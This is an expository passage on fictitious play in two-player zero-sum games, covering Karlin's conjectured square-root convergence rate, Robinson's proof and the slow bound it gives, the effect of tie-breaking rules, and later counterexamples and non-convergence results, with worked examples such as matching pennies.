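# Karlin's conjecture on how fast fictitious play converges in zero-sum games

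## Fictitious play and the rate Karlin conjectured

Fictitious play is a procedure for solving two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The players repeat the same game. In each round, each player treats the frequencies of the opponent's past actions as the opponent's strategy and plays an action that does best against it. George W. Brown proposed the procedure in *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions* (1949), a RAND Corporation report. Julia Robinson proved in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (1951) that it converges to the solution of every zero-sum game.

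Samuel Karlin (1959), in *Mathematical Methods and Theory in Games, Programming, and Economics*, conjectured that after $t$ rounds of fictitious play the error is at most of order $1/\sqrt{t}$. *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) refutes the conjecture when ties between equally good actions are broken adversarially. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives a counterexample in which no ties arise after the first round. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) shows that for any fixed $c > 0$, there are games in which the error falls more slowly than $t^{-c}$.

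### The game and the duality gap

A finite zero-sum game is given by a payoff matrix $A$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. The row player picks a row $i$ and the column player simultaneously picks a column $j$. The column player pays the row player the entry $a_{ij}$, or receives money from the row player if the entry is negative. The row player therefore wants large entries and the column player wants small ones.

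Either player may randomise. A mixed strategy is a list of probabilities, one for each action, adding up to 1. Write $p$ for the row player's and $q$ for the column player's. The average payment is then

$$p^\top A q = \sum_{i,j} p_i\, a_{ij}\, q_j .$$

Against $q$, row $i$ earns $(Aq)_i$ on average, so the row player's best responses are the rows where the vector $Aq$ has its largest entry. Against $p$, the column player's best responses are the columns where $A^\top p$ has its smallest entry. (The superscript $\top$ swaps rows and columns.)

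John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 is the reason such games have solutions at all. For every matrix,

$$\max_p \min_j (A^\top p)_j \;=\; \min_q \max_i (Aq)_i \;=\; v .$$

The number $v$ is the value of the game. The row player has a mixed strategy that guarantees an average payoff of at least $v$ whatever the opponent does, and the column player has one that keeps the row player's average payoff to at most $v$. A pair of such strategies is a Nash equilibrium, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

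To speak of speed one needs a measure of how far a pair $(p,q)$ is from equilibrium. The usual one is the duality gap,

$$\mathrm{Gap}(p,q) = \max_i (Aq)_i - \min_j (A^\top p)_j .$$

Adding and subtracting the actual payment $p^\top A q$ splits it into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(p,q) = \Big[\max_i (Aq)_i - p^\top A q\Big] + \Big[p^\top A q - \min_j (A^\top p)_j\Big].$$

The first bracket is what the row player could gain by switching to a best response, and the second is what the column player could gain. Neither can be negative, so the gap is zero exactly when neither player can gain, which is a Nash equilibrium. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019) give a short proof in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices*.

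The two terms of the gap are also useful separately, because the value always lies between them. UCLA's *Approximating the Solution*, a chapter of course notes, has a worked example with three actions on each side. After 13 rounds of fictitious play the row player has used the three rows 5, 6 and 2 times. Mixing them in those proportions guarantees at least 5/13, about 0.385. The column player's first two plays, one on each of the first two columns, already give a mix that concedes at most 0.5. Someone who had never solved the game could stop there, knowing that the value lies between 0.385 and 0.5. (It is 0.5.)

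### The procedure

Fictitious play needs only two count vectors. The vector $x_t$ records how many times the row player has played each row in the first $t$ rounds, and $y_t$ does the same for the column player. The frequencies $x_t/t$ and $y_t/t$ are mixed strategies, and the gap of this pair should shrink as play continues.

Multiplying the counts by the matrix gives the scores. The score of row $i$ is $(Ay_t)_i$, the total the row player would have earned by always playing row $i$ against the column player's past moves. The score of column $j$ is $(A^\top x_t)_j$, the total the row player would have earned if the column player had always played column $j$, so the column player prefers columns with low scores.

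In round $t+1$ the players choose

$$i_{t+1} \in \arg\max_i (Ay_t)_i, \qquad j_{t+1} \in \arg\min_j (A^\top x_t)_j ,$$

where "arg max" stands for the set of actions with the largest score and "arg min" for the set with the smallest. Each player then adds 1 to the count of the chosen action. Dividing all scores by $t$ would not change which one is largest, so the players can work with totals and ignore the averages. All counts start at zero, which means that all scores do too, and the first round is a free choice. After $t$ rounds the gap is

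$$\mathrm{Gap}\!\left(\frac{x_t}{t},\frac{y_t}{t}\right)=\frac{\max_i (Ay_t)_i-\min_j (A^\top x_t)_j}{t}.$$

Markakis and Santorinaios (2026), in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, write the same update as a running average. The new mixed strategy puts weight $t/(t+1)$ on the old one and $1/(t+1)$ on the latest best response. Early plays therefore change the average a lot. By round 1,000 a single play has weight 1/1,000, and undoing a long stretch of bad play takes about as many rounds as the stretch itself.

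In this version the players update simultaneously. Brown's own players took turns, so the second player had already seen the first player's latest choice. Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, traced how this alternating version dropped out of the literature and found that it is the only one Karlin's book describes. Robinson's proof and Daskalakis and Pan's counterexample cover both versions, so the difference hardly matters for the early results, although Robinson observed that alternating play seemed to converge faster in numerical examples. Wang's results and those of the 2026 paper are for simultaneous play, and from here on "fictitious play" means that version.

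### Matching pennies by hand

In matching pennies each player shows one side of a coin. The row player wins 1 if the sides match and the column player wins 1 if they differ:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The game's value is 0, and in its only equilibrium each player plays heads with probability 1/2. Suppose a player chooses heads whenever heads and tails are equally good.

In round 1 all scores are zero, so both players play heads. The row player's scores are then 1 for heads and −1 for tails. The column player's scores are the same, but the column player wants the lower one. The gap is (1 − (−1))/1 = 2. It comes entirely from the column player, who could turn a loss of 1 into a win of 1 by switching to tails.

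In round 2 the row player plays heads again and the column player switches to tails. The column player has now shown each side once, so both row scores are 0. The row player has shown heads twice, so the column scores are 2 and −2. The gap is (0 + 2)/2 = 1.

In round 3 the row player faces a tie and plays heads, by the tie-breaking rule. The column player plays tails again. The best row score rises to 1 and the lowest column score falls to −3, so the gap rises to (1 + 3)/3 = 4/3. Fictitious play converges in the long run, but the gap need not fall in every round.

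The table continues to round 8, with heads first and tails second in each pair.

| Round | Row plays | Column plays | Row counts | Column counts | Row scores | Column scores | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | heads | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 2 |
| 2 | heads | tails | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, −2 | 1 |
| 3 | heads | tails | 3, 0 | 1, 2 | −1, 1 | 3, −3 | 4/3 |
| 4 | tails | tails | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | −2, 2 | 2, −2 | 1 |
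| 5 | tails | tails | 3, 2 | 1, 4 | −3, 3 | 1, −1 | 4/5 |
| 6 | tails | tails | 3, 3 | 1, 5 | −4, 4 | 0, 0 | 2/3 |
| 7 | tails | heads | 3, 4 | 2, 5 | −3, 3 | −1, 1 | 4/7 |
| 8 | tails | heads | 3, 5 | 3, 5 | −2, 2 | −2, 2 | 1/2 |

The numerator of the gap is 2 for the first two rounds and 4 from round 3 to round 14. It reaches 6 in round 15, 8 in round 21, 10 in round 45 and 12 in round 55. It never stops growing, but it grows slowly, roughly as $\sqrt{2t}$, so dividing by $t$ gives a gap of roughly $\sqrt{2}/\sqrt{t}$.

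### Rates of convergence

Results on convergence speed usually omit constants such as that $\sqrt{2}$ and keep only the power of $t$. Once $t$ is large enough, a gap of $O(t^{-1/2})$ is at most some constant times $t^{-1/2}$, and a gap of $\Omega(t^{-1/2})$ is at least some positive constant times $t^{-1/2}$. A gap of $\Theta(t^{-1/2})$ is both, as in the matching-pennies run above. An upper bound on the gap ($O$) therefore guarantees that fictitious play converges at least that fast, while a lower bound ($\Omega$) shows that it converges no faster.

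A small change in the exponent greatly changes the number of rounds needed to shrink the gap. If the gap is exactly $t^{-1/2}$, it reaches 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000, so making it ten times smaller takes 100 times as many rounds. If it is $t^{-1/3}$, it reaches 0.1 after 1,000 rounds and 0.01 after a million, a factor of 1,000. With $t^{-1/4}$, the factor is 10,000.

### Karlin's conjecture

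Karlin's conjecture is that the square-root rate holds in every zero-sum game. Written out in full: for every payoff matrix $A$ there is a constant $C_A$ such that, whenever both players follow fictitious play,

$$\mathrm{Gap}\!\left(\frac{x_t}{t},\frac{y_t}{t}\right)\le \frac{C_A}{\sqrt{t}}\qquad\text{for all } t\ge 1 .$$

The constant may depend on the matrix, as Daskalakis and Pan spell out. It must, because multiplying every payoff by ten makes the gap ten times as large without changing the players' choices. But the exponent 1/2 must be the same for every matrix. A game with a thousand actions may have a far larger constant than matching pennies, but the bound on the gap must shrink at the same rate in both. Robinson's proof also gives a bound, but its exponent gets worse with every action added.

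No rate faster than $t^{-1/2}$ can hold across all games, because matching pennies already gives a lower bound of that order, as Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein (2013) point out in *On the Rate of Convergence of Fictitious Play*. Karlin's guess was also natural because many other learning procedures for zero-sum games converge at a rate of $t^{-1/2}$, as Daskalakis and Pan note.

Because the conjecture leaves the constant free, refuting it takes one matrix and one legitimate run on which $\sqrt{t}$ times the gap grows without bound. A computer simulation alone cannot establish such growth, however slow convergence looks after a million rounds, because a larger constant would fit every round seen so far. The counterexamples therefore all come with proofs that cover every scale of $t$.

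### Ties, and the two forms of the conjecture

In fictitious play, each player picks a best response. When two actions tie for the best score, the player may pick either, so the same game has many valid runs. A tie-breaking rule determines which action the player picks.

The tie-breaking rule can change the exponent of the convergence rate, even in matching pennies. Suppose the first round is the same as before, but a player who faces a tie always switches away from the side just played. The row player then shows tails in round 3, and the gap is 2/3 instead of 4/3. The numerator stays at 2 in later rounds because the scores return to their round-2 values in round 10 and repeat every eight rounds, so the gap is exactly $2/t$. By round 55 it is about 0.036, compared with 0.22 under the heads-first rule.

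If friendly choices can speed the procedure up, hostile ones might slow it down. It is useful to distinguish three sorts of rule:

- A fixed rule follows one constant order of preference, such as "heads before tails". Mathematicians also call it lexicographic.
- A random rule draws lots among the tied actions.
- An adversarial rule chooses afresh at every tie, with an eye to the whole history, so as to keep the gap large.

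According to Daskalakis and Pan, Karlin's formulation allows arbitrary tie-breaking choices at every step, including adversarial ones. They use *strong conjecture* for the claim that the square-root rate holds however ties are broken, and *weak conjecture* for the claim that it holds when ties are broken by a fixed order or at random. Wang states the weak form for fixed orders and adds the case in which no ties occur.

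Which of the two forms counts as Karlin's conjecture is partly a matter of taste. Daskalakis and Pan's reading fits Karlin's wording better, and their counterexample refutes the conjecture as he stated it. In their 2019 paper, Abernethy and colleagues replied that the original statement was imprecise, since "the best response" does not pick out a single action when there are ties, and that a player who adapts every tie-break to the history is not very natural. They observed that programmers get a fixed order by default from a minimum or maximum function. In game theory, a fixed order can also represent a player with settled preferences between otherwise equal actions. The weak form stayed open until Wang refuted it in 2025.

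The weak form is harder to refute, because any run that refutes it also refutes the strong form, while the converse does not hold. The most decisive counterexample would be a game without ties, since every tie-breaking rule would lead to the same run and the result could not be attributed to the rule. All actions tie in round 1, when every score is zero, so "no ties" always means no ties after the first round.

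### Symmetric games

To avoid tracking two count vectors and two score vectors at once, much of the later work uses games in which both players face the same problem. A zero-sum game is symmetric if its matrix is skew-symmetric, meaning that it equals minus its own transpose, $A=-A^\top$. In rock-paper-scissors, the standard example, if I play rock and you play paper, I lose what I would have won had we swapped moves. Matching pennies is not symmetric in this sense, since one player wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ.

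In a symmetric game, if both players break ties the same way, their counts are always equal. The counts are all zero at the start. Suppose they are equal after $t$ rounds, with $x_t=y_t=z_t$. The row player picks an action with the largest entry in $Az_t$, and the column player picks one with the smallest entry in $A^\top z_t=-Az_t$. Both are therefore choosing from the same set of best responses. Since they break ties the same way, they choose the same action, and their counts are equal again after round $t+1$.

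One count vector and one score vector are now enough. Call the largest current score the score height, $H_t=\max_i (Az_t)_i$. Then

$$\mathrm{Gap}\!\left(\frac{z_t}{t},\frac{z_t}{t}\right)=\frac{\max_i (Az_t)_i-\min_j(-Az_t)_j}{t}=\frac{2H_t}{t}.$$

The gap is twice the score height divided by the number of rounds $t$. For symmetric games with a common start, Karlin's conjecture is therefore equivalent to the claim that the height grows no faster than the square root of $t$. Wang notes that a height of order $t^a$ gives a gap of order $t^{a-1}$, so the slow rate $t^{-1/3}$, for instance, requires a symmetric game whose height grows like $t^{2/3}$. If the best response is unique in every round after the first, the assumption about ties is unnecessary, because a shared first action is enough to keep the two players' actions identical, as Abernethy and colleagues remark in their 2026 paper.

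A three-action game of Brandt and colleagues makes a good exercise in this bookkeeping. Its matrix is

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1&-\varepsilon\\1&0&-\varepsilon\\\varepsilon&\varepsilon&0\end{pmatrix},$$

with $\varepsilon$ a small positive number, say 1/1,024. The third action beats both of the others, if only by $\varepsilon$, and the only equilibrium is for both players to use it all the time. Let both start with the first action. Playing an action adds its column of the matrix to the scores, so after round 1 the scores are 0, 1 and $\varepsilon$. The second action is now best, and each time the players use it the first score drops by 1, the second stays where it is and the third gains $\varepsilon$. After $t$ rounds the scores are $-(t-1)$, 1 and $\varepsilon t$. The third action draws level only when $\varepsilon t=1$, in round 1,024.

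For 1,024 rounds, neither player uses the one action that belongs to the equilibrium. Yet the score height stays at 1, and the duality gap is $2/t$, which is 0.002 by round 1,000. The players' strategies look nothing like the equilibrium, but the gap is small because it measures payoffs, and they would gain almost nothing by moving to the equilibrium. Halving $\varepsilon$ doubles the wait. Brandt and colleagues took this as a reason to doubt that fictitious play explains how people arrive at equilibrium, but it is not evidence against Karlin's conjecture, which concerns only payoffs.

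## Robinson's convergence proof and the slow bound it gives

When Brown proposed fictitious play, he conjectured that it solves every zero-sum game. Robinson proved this for every payoff matrix and every way of breaking ties, so the duality gap tends to zero on every run.

Robinson did not state how fast fictitious play converges, but her proof implies a bound on the speed. This was still the best known bound for general games when Daskalakis and Pan wrote in 2014. Because of how the proof works, the bound is far weaker than Karlin's conjectured rate of $t^{-1/2}$ in all but the smallest games.

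### Starting in the middle of a run

The proof is by induction on the size of the matrix. Robinson assumes that the gap shrinks in every game obtained by deleting rows or columns, and deduces that it shrinks in the full game. To apply this assumption, she treats a stretch of a long run as a run of its own. Such a stretch does not begin with all scores at zero, so she needs a version of fictitious play that allows other starting scores.

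She calls this version a vector system. Write $V_t$ for the list of row scores after $t$ rounds and $U_t$ for the list of column scores. They may start anywhere, as long as the largest row score equals the smallest column score:

$$\max V_0=\min U_0 .$$

From then on the players choose best responses and update the scores as usual. Ordinary fictitious play is the case where all scores start at zero.

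Let $D_t=\max V_t-\min U_t$. In an ordinary run, the duality gap is $D_t/t$. In every vector system, $D_0=0$. Each score changes by at most $a$ per round, where $a$ is the largest absolute payoff in the matrix, so $D_t$ grows by at most $2a$ per round. Robinson has to show that $D_t$ grows more slowly than $t$ in the long run, meaning that for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a threshold after which $D_t<\varepsilon t$. The same threshold must work for all permitted starting scores, because the stretch could come from anywhere in a run.

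### Blocks with and without an idle action

Robinson divides a run into blocks of $L$ rounds each. She calls a row or column eligible in a block if it is a best response at some moment during the block, whether or not the player picks it.

Suppose every row and every column is eligible in some block. Take the column with the highest score at the end of the block. At some moment in the block it had the lowest score. Since then its score has risen by at most $aL$, and the lowest score has fallen by at most $aL$, so all the column scores end the block within $2aL$ of each other. The same bound holds for the row scores.

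One more fact ties the two lists together: the smallest row score is never above the largest column score. In an ordinary run, averaging the row scores with the row player's frequencies gives $x_t^\top A y_t/t$, and averaging the column scores with the column player's frequencies gives the same number. The smallest row score is at most this average and the largest column score is at least this average. (Robinson's starting condition preserves the inequality for other starting scores.) At the end of the block, therefore,

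$$\max V-\min U\;\le\;(\min V+2aL)-(\max U-2aL)\;\le\;4aL .$$

If every action is eligible in a block, the numerator is at most $4aL$ at the end of the block, however large it was before.

The other possibility is that some action, say a row, is idle: it is not a best response at any moment in the block. Then the row player never picks it, and deleting it from the matrix would not change a single choice by either player. The block is a run of fictitious play in a smaller game, except that its starting scores may break the rule for vector systems. Robinson repairs this by adding the current numerator $D_s$ to every column score. The column player's choices stay the same, since all the columns move up together, and the smallest column score now equals the largest row score. If $D'_L$ is the numerator that the smaller game builds up from this fresh start, then

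$$D_{s+L}=D_s+D'_L .$$

So a block with an idle action adds only the error that the smaller game would have produced by itself in $L$ rounds. The proof uses this to extend the error bound from smaller matrices to larger ones.

### Completing the induction

By the induction assumption, Robinson can choose $L$ large enough that $D'_L<\tfrac12\varepsilon L$ in every smaller game. Consider a run of $t$ rounds, with any rounds left over from the division into blocks placed at the beginning. Look back from round $t$ to the last block in which every action was eligible. The numerator was at most $4aL$ when that block ended, and each later block has added less than $\tfrac12\varepsilon L$. If there was no such block, the leftover rounds contributed at most $2aL$ and the blocks with idle actions contributed the rest. Either way,

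$$D_t<4aL+\tfrac12\varepsilon t ,$$

and the right-hand side is at most $\varepsilon t$ once $t\ge 8aL/\varepsilon$.

The induction starts from a game with one row and one column. Each player has only one choice, so both scores change by the same amount each round and the numerator stays at zero. Adding rows and columns one at a time then gives the theorem for every matrix.

### The rate inside the proof

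The threshold $8aL/\varepsilon$ contains the rate. Going from an $m$-by-$n$ game down to a one-by-one game takes $k=m+n-2$ deletions. Let $N_k(\varepsilon)$ be the number of rounds after which the proof guarantees a gap below $\varepsilon$ in a game that is $k$ deletions away from one-by-one. Since the smaller games must meet the stricter target $\varepsilon/2$,

$$N_0(\varepsilon)=1,\qquad N_k(\varepsilon)=\frac{8a}{\varepsilon}\,N_{k-1}\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right).$$

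The first few values are $8a/\varepsilon$, then $2(8a/\varepsilon)^2$, then $8(8a/\varepsilon)^3$. In general,

$$N_k(\varepsilon)=2^{k(k-1)/2}\left(\frac{8a}{\varepsilon}\right)^{k}.$$

Each extra row or column therefore multiplies the waiting time by at least another $8a/\varepsilon$. Solving for $\varepsilon$ turns the waiting time into a bound on the gap after $t$ rounds:

$$\mathrm{Gap}\;\le\;8a\cdot 2^{(m+n-3)/2}\;t^{-1/(m+n-2)} .$$

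Abernethy and colleagues (2026) credit the explicit rate $O(t^{-1/(m+n-2)})$ to Harold N. Shapiro, who published it in *Communications on Pure and Applied Mathematics* in 1958. Brandt and colleagues report that the $O$ in Shapiro's bound hides a factor of $a\cdot 2^{m+n}$. This factor is larger than the one above for games of any interesting size, but both grow exponentially with the number of actions.

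The table gives the number of rounds the bound requires for a gap of 0.1, ignoring constants. With constants also ignored, Karlin's rate requires 100 rounds for every size.

| Size of game | Exponent in Robinson's bound | Rounds for a gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 | 1/2 | 100 |
| 2 by 3 | 1/3 | 1,000 |
| 3 by 3 | 1/4 | 10,000 |
| 5 by 5 | 1/8 | 100 million |
| 10 by 10 | 1/18 | $10^{18}$ |

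At a billion rounds per second, $10^{18}$ rounds would take about 32 years. The constants make the guarantee far worse. For a 10-by-10 game with payoffs between −1 and 1, the factor in front of $t^{-1/18}$ is about 2,900, and the bound does not reach 0.1 until about $10^{80}$ rounds. In his lectures *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), Tim Roughgarden describes Robinson's proof as giving only an exponential bound on the number of rounds.

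### How loose the bound is

These numbers are guarantees, and actual play usually converges much faster. For example, in a game with one row and $n$ columns, the column player moves to the column with the smallest entry in round 2 and stays there. The numerator never exceeds $2a$, so the gap is at most $2a/t$, while the general bound gives only $t^{-1/(n-1)}$. The general bound is weaker because its proof accounts for every column, although only one is played after round 1.

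More generally, the induction assumes the worst case for the smaller games in every block, even though a single run may not be able to contain so many bad blocks. It also uses very little about fictitious play itself. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (Cloud, Wang and Kerr, 2022) adapts the proof to players who best respond to scores that are each off by less than $a$. The adapted proof gives the same exponent with somewhat larger constants. A proof that tolerates such errors is unlikely to use whatever makes exact best responses converge quickly.

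Researchers suspected early on that fictitious play converges faster than Robinson's bound guarantees. In *A New Kind of Fictitious Play*, Washburn (2001) called square-root convergence typical of computational experience and mentioned a proof of it by Zafra in which a subtle technical point was still unresolved. Wang's counterexample has since shown that no such proof can cover all games.

No one can improve Robinson's exponent much if ties can be broken arbitrarily. Under adversarial tie-breaking, fictitious play on the $n$-by-$n$ identity matrix has a gap of order $t^{-1/n}$. Her bound is $t^{-1/(2n-2)}$, so the two exponents differ by less than a factor of two. According to Abernethy and colleagues, it is still open whether $n$-by-$n$ games can be about that slow under a fixed tie-breaking rule.

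### Two-by-two games

When each player has two actions, $m+n-2=2$ and the exponent is 1/2. Robinson's theorem covers every tie-breaking rule, so even the strong form of Karlin's conjecture holds for all 2-by-2 games. The constant is $8\sqrt2\,a$, or about $11.3a$. In matching pennies, where $a=1$, the heads-first run in the previous section had a gap of roughly $\sqrt2/\sqrt t$, an eighth of the bound.

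No better exponent is possible. Daskalakis and Pan give an explicit run on the 2-by-2 identity matrix,

$$I_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

which is matching pennies in another form: doubling every entry and subtracting 1 gives the matching-pennies matrix, which leaves all best responses alone and doubles the gap. The players break each tie in whichever way makes the next gap larger. After $t=2k(2k-1)$ rounds, for $k=1,2,3,\dots$, both column scores equal $k(2k-1)$ and the larger row score is $(k+1)(2k-1)$. The numerator is then $2k-1$, and

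$$\mathrm{Gap}=\frac{2k-1}{2k(2k-1)}=\frac1{2k}.$$

The gap is 1/2 after 2 rounds, 1/4 after 12 and 1/6 after 30. It takes 9,900 rounds to reach 1/100. Since $t$ is just under $(2k)^2$, the gap at these times is just under $1/\sqrt t$.

Between one of these times and the next, the players follow the same pattern, but it takes more rounds each time. Suppose the first row has the higher score. Both players choose their first action once. Then, for $4k$ rounds, the row player stays with the first row while the column player uses the second column. Finally, both use their second action for $4k+1$ rounds. These $8k+2$ rounds raise the numerator by 2. The roles of the two actions then swap, and the pattern repeats with $k+1$ in place of $k$.

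The slow rate does not depend on such careful choices. Abernethy and colleagues (2019) prove a lower bound of the same order for the identity matrix when a fixed order breaks all ties. The exponent 1/2 is therefore the exact worst case for 2-by-2 games, but some runs converge faster. For example, always switching at a tie gave a gap of $2/t$ in matching pennies.

### Gaps, strategies and actions

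Robinson's theorem proves only that the gap converges to zero. People also say that fictitious play "converges" when they mean that the players' frequencies settle down or that the players end up choosing equilibrium actions, but the theorem doesn't prove either of these.

The theorem implies a weaker result for the players' empirical frequencies. The gap varies continuously with the two mixed strategies and is zero only at equilibria, so the frequencies must approach the set of equilibria. They converge to the equilibrium if the game has only one, but if it has many, they may keep moving around in the set without converging to any one of them.

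The actions themselves often never settle. In matching pennies, each player's share of heads tends to 1/2, so both players keep switching between heads and tails forever, and their runs of each get longer and longer. *Strong Convergence to Mixed Equilibria in Fictitious Play* (2015) uses "strong convergence" to mean that the players' round-by-round strategies converge to equilibrium, and calls convergence of the averages "weak". Karlin's conjecture requires only that the gap shrink at a certain rate, not that either kind of convergence occur.

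### Exponentially long waits for an equilibrium action

In work first published in 2010, Brandt and colleagues showed that the gap can become small long before the players use an equilibrium action. In their three-action game from the previous section, with $\varepsilon=2^{-k}$, the players may go $2^k$ rounds without using the equilibrium action. Writing down the payoff $2^{-k}$ takes only about $k$ binary digits, so the wait is exponential in the length of the game's description.

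Brandt and colleagues also found long delays without a tiny payoff, in symmetric games where every payoff is −1, 0 or 1. The game for a given $k$ has $2k+1$ actions, of which only the last $k$ belong to the equilibrium, and again $2^k$ rounds can pass before the players use any of them. In the nine-action version ($k=4$), the players use the first five actions 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 times, respectively, so 16 rounds pass without an equilibrium action. With 21 actions, the wait is 1,024 rounds. This result is somewhat weaker because it requires ties to be broken unfavorably, whereas the three-action game requires only an unfavorable first round.

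This does not contradict Karlin's conjecture. In the nine-action game the score height is still 1 after 15 rounds, so the gap is 2/15, and a player who switched to a best response would gain only 1/15 per round. Daskalakis and Pan add that the result does not rule out the players' frequencies converging to equilibrium at the rate $t^{-1/2}$. This is possible because the constant may depend on the game. In the three-action game with $\varepsilon=1/1{,}024$, the players use the wrong actions for at most 1,025 rounds and the right one from then on, so the share of wrong actions after $t$ rounds is at most 1 and at most $1{,}025/t$. It is therefore always below $33/\sqrt t$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ would need a larger constant, and a bound of the form $C_A/\sqrt t$ can be useless in practice if $C_A$ is enormous.

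### Frequencies that never settle

In April 2026 Moon, in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026), proved that in some games the empirical strategies have no limit, whatever the tie-breaking rule. The simplest example has two rows and three columns:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1/4\\0&1&1/4\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the row player uses the first row with probability $p$, the column player's expected losses from the three columns are $p$, $1-p$ and $1/4$, respectively. The row player can therefore secure the value of the game, $1/4$, with any $p$ between $1/4$ and $3/4$. The column player's only equilibrium strategy is to always play the third column.

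Suppose the row player's share of first-row plays is strictly between 1/4 and 3/4. The column player then chooses the third column, which adds 1/4 to both row scores. The row with the higher score stays ahead, so the row player keeps choosing it, and the share moves towards one end of the interval. The column player switches to a column that favours the other row only after the share has passed that end. That row soon takes the lead, and the share moves back the other way. Getting from 3/4 down to 1/4 takes about twice as many rounds as all the play before it, because the share is an average over every round so far. Each swing therefore takes more rounds than the last, but the swings don't get smaller. In Moon's simulation of 10,000 rounds, with random tie-breaking, the share kept going back and forth between 1/4 and 3/4.

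The share cannot settle at 3/4, an endpoint of the interval. Near 3/4, the column player's only sensible choices are the second column, which favours the second row, and the third, which gives both rows the same payoff. Moon shows that the column player must leave the third column infinitely often, so the second row's advantage would keep growing until the row player stopped using the first row. The share would then move away from 3/4. Moon extends this to larger games with a counting argument, with some help from the AI model Claude in exploring and formalising it.

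The general theorem makes three assumptions about the game:

- Neither player has a strictly dominated action, meaning one that some other action or mixture beats against everything the opponent can do.
- One player's set of equilibrium strategies has positive measure. With two actions this means an interval of probabilities, and with three it means a region with some area, so a single point or a line segment would not be enough.
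- Every equilibrium strategy of that player gives positive probability to every action.

The player's empirical strategy must also start outside the equilibrium set. Ordinary fictitious play meets this condition, because starting with no past plays counts as starting outside the set. Under these assumptions, that player's empirical strategy cannot converge to any point.

Such games are special, because if the payoffs come from a continuous random distribution, the equilibrium is almost surely unique and the frequencies converge. Several equilibria are more likely when payoffs are whole numbers or have some other structure. Moon's assumptions are sufficient for the frequencies not to converge, but it is not known exactly which games behave this way. In simulations of a three-by-four game whose equilibrium strategies form only a line segment, some runs seemed to settle near the segment's midpoint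 and others kept drifting along it.

Tie-breaking can determine whether the frequencies of play converge to a limit, which the theorem does not guarantee. In a game with two identical rows and one column, every strategy is an equilibrium. The frequencies converge if the row player always chooses the first row or breaks ties at random. But Moon constructs a rule under which the share of second-row plays returns to 1/2 and to 2/3 infinitely often.

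None of this slows the gap's convergence to zero, which Robinson's theorem guarantees in all these games. It does affect when to stop, because a player who knows nothing about the payoff matrix might wait for the frequencies to stop changing, which never happens in Moon's games.

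## Why the error persists: scores rise when the best response changes

In the heads-first run of matching pennies, the numerator of the duality gap stayed the same for long stretches and rose only in the last round before a player switched sides. The same holds in every zero-sum game, so the speed at which fictitious play converges depends on how often the players switch and how much error each switch adds.

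### The height and the changes

The proof is shortest for symmetric games, where both players choose the same action in every round. Call that action the leader. If the leader in round $t+1$ is action $i$, its score equals the score height, $(Az_t)_i=H_t$. Playing it adds column $i$ of the matrix to the scores. The entry $a_{ii}$ is zero, because an action earns nothing against itself in a symmetric game, so the leader's own score stays where it is:

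$$H_{t+1}\;\ge\;(Az_{t+1})_i\;=\;H_t+a_{ii}\;=\;H_t .$$

The height therefore never falls. If the players choose $i$ again in round $t+2$, then $i$ still has the highest score and $H_{t+1}=H_t$. If they change to another action $j$, then

$$H_{t+1}=(Az_t)_j+a_{ji}\;\le\;H_t+a ,$$

where $a$ is the largest absolute payoff in the matrix. Wang proves the first part, that the height never falls and rises only at a change, in two lines. Adding up the rises gives a bound on the error. If the leader changes $K_t$ times in the first $t+1$ rounds, then

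$$H_t\le a\,K_t\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{Gap}\le\frac{2a\,K_t}{t}.$$

This is why the gap was so small in Brandt and colleagues' three-action game, where the players changed action only once in the first thousand rounds.

The argument also gives the exact size of each rise. Suppose $j$ is $d$ points behind the leader just before the round in which it overtakes. In that round $j$ gains $a_{ji}$, so it ends $a_{ji}-d$ above the old height, and this difference is the rise. If $j$ exactly ties the leader and the players switch to it at once, the height stays the same.

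The same is true of games that are not symmetric. While the players repeat the pair $(i,j)$, the best row score and the lowest column score both change by $a_{ij}$ per round, so the difference between them is constant. A change by either player can raise it by at most $2a$. In the matching-pennies table, the row player's two scores are tied after round 2, but the heads-first rule keeps the row player on heads for one more round. Tails is then 2 points ahead, and the numerator rises from 2 to 4. After round 6 the column player's scores are tied and the same rule makes the column player switch immediately, so the numerator stays at 4.

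### How many changes a slow rate needs

If each run is longer than the last by a fixed amount, as in rock-paper-scissors with a fixed tie-breaking order, the square-root rate follows. Suppose the $k$-th run lasts at least $ck$ rounds for some constant $c>0$. By the time of the $K$-th change, at least

$$c\,(1+2+\dots+K)\;\ge\;\tfrac12 cK^2$$

rounds have passed. So $K_t\le\sqrt{2t/c}$, and the gap is at most $2a\sqrt{2/c}\;/\sqrt t$.

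Runs should lengthen as scores rise. A rival gains on the leader by at most $a$ per round, so if it starts behind by an amount proportional to $H$, it needs a number of rounds proportional to $H$ to catch up. Longer runs then slow the growth of the scores. If each run lasts at least $bH$ rounds and raises $H$ by at most $a$, then $H$ grows by at most about $a/(bH)$ per round, which gives $H\lesssim\sqrt{2at/b}$.

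This reasoning assumes, without justification, that the next leader starts far behind. In a symmetric game with an equilibrium $p^*$ that uses every action, $Ap^*=0$, so the average of the scores weighted by $p^*$ is always zero. Some action must therefore have a score of zero or less, which puts it at least $H$ behind the leader. But that action need not be the next to lead. In a larger game, several other actions can have scores just below the leader's and lead in turn for short runs, even when $H$ is already large.

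A counterexample to Karlin's conjecture has to keep producing such short runs. A gap of order $t^{-1/3}$ requires a height of order $t^{2/3}$, and therefore at least that many changes, up to a constant. The table compares the slow rates with Karlin's conjectured rate after a million rounds, ignoring constants.

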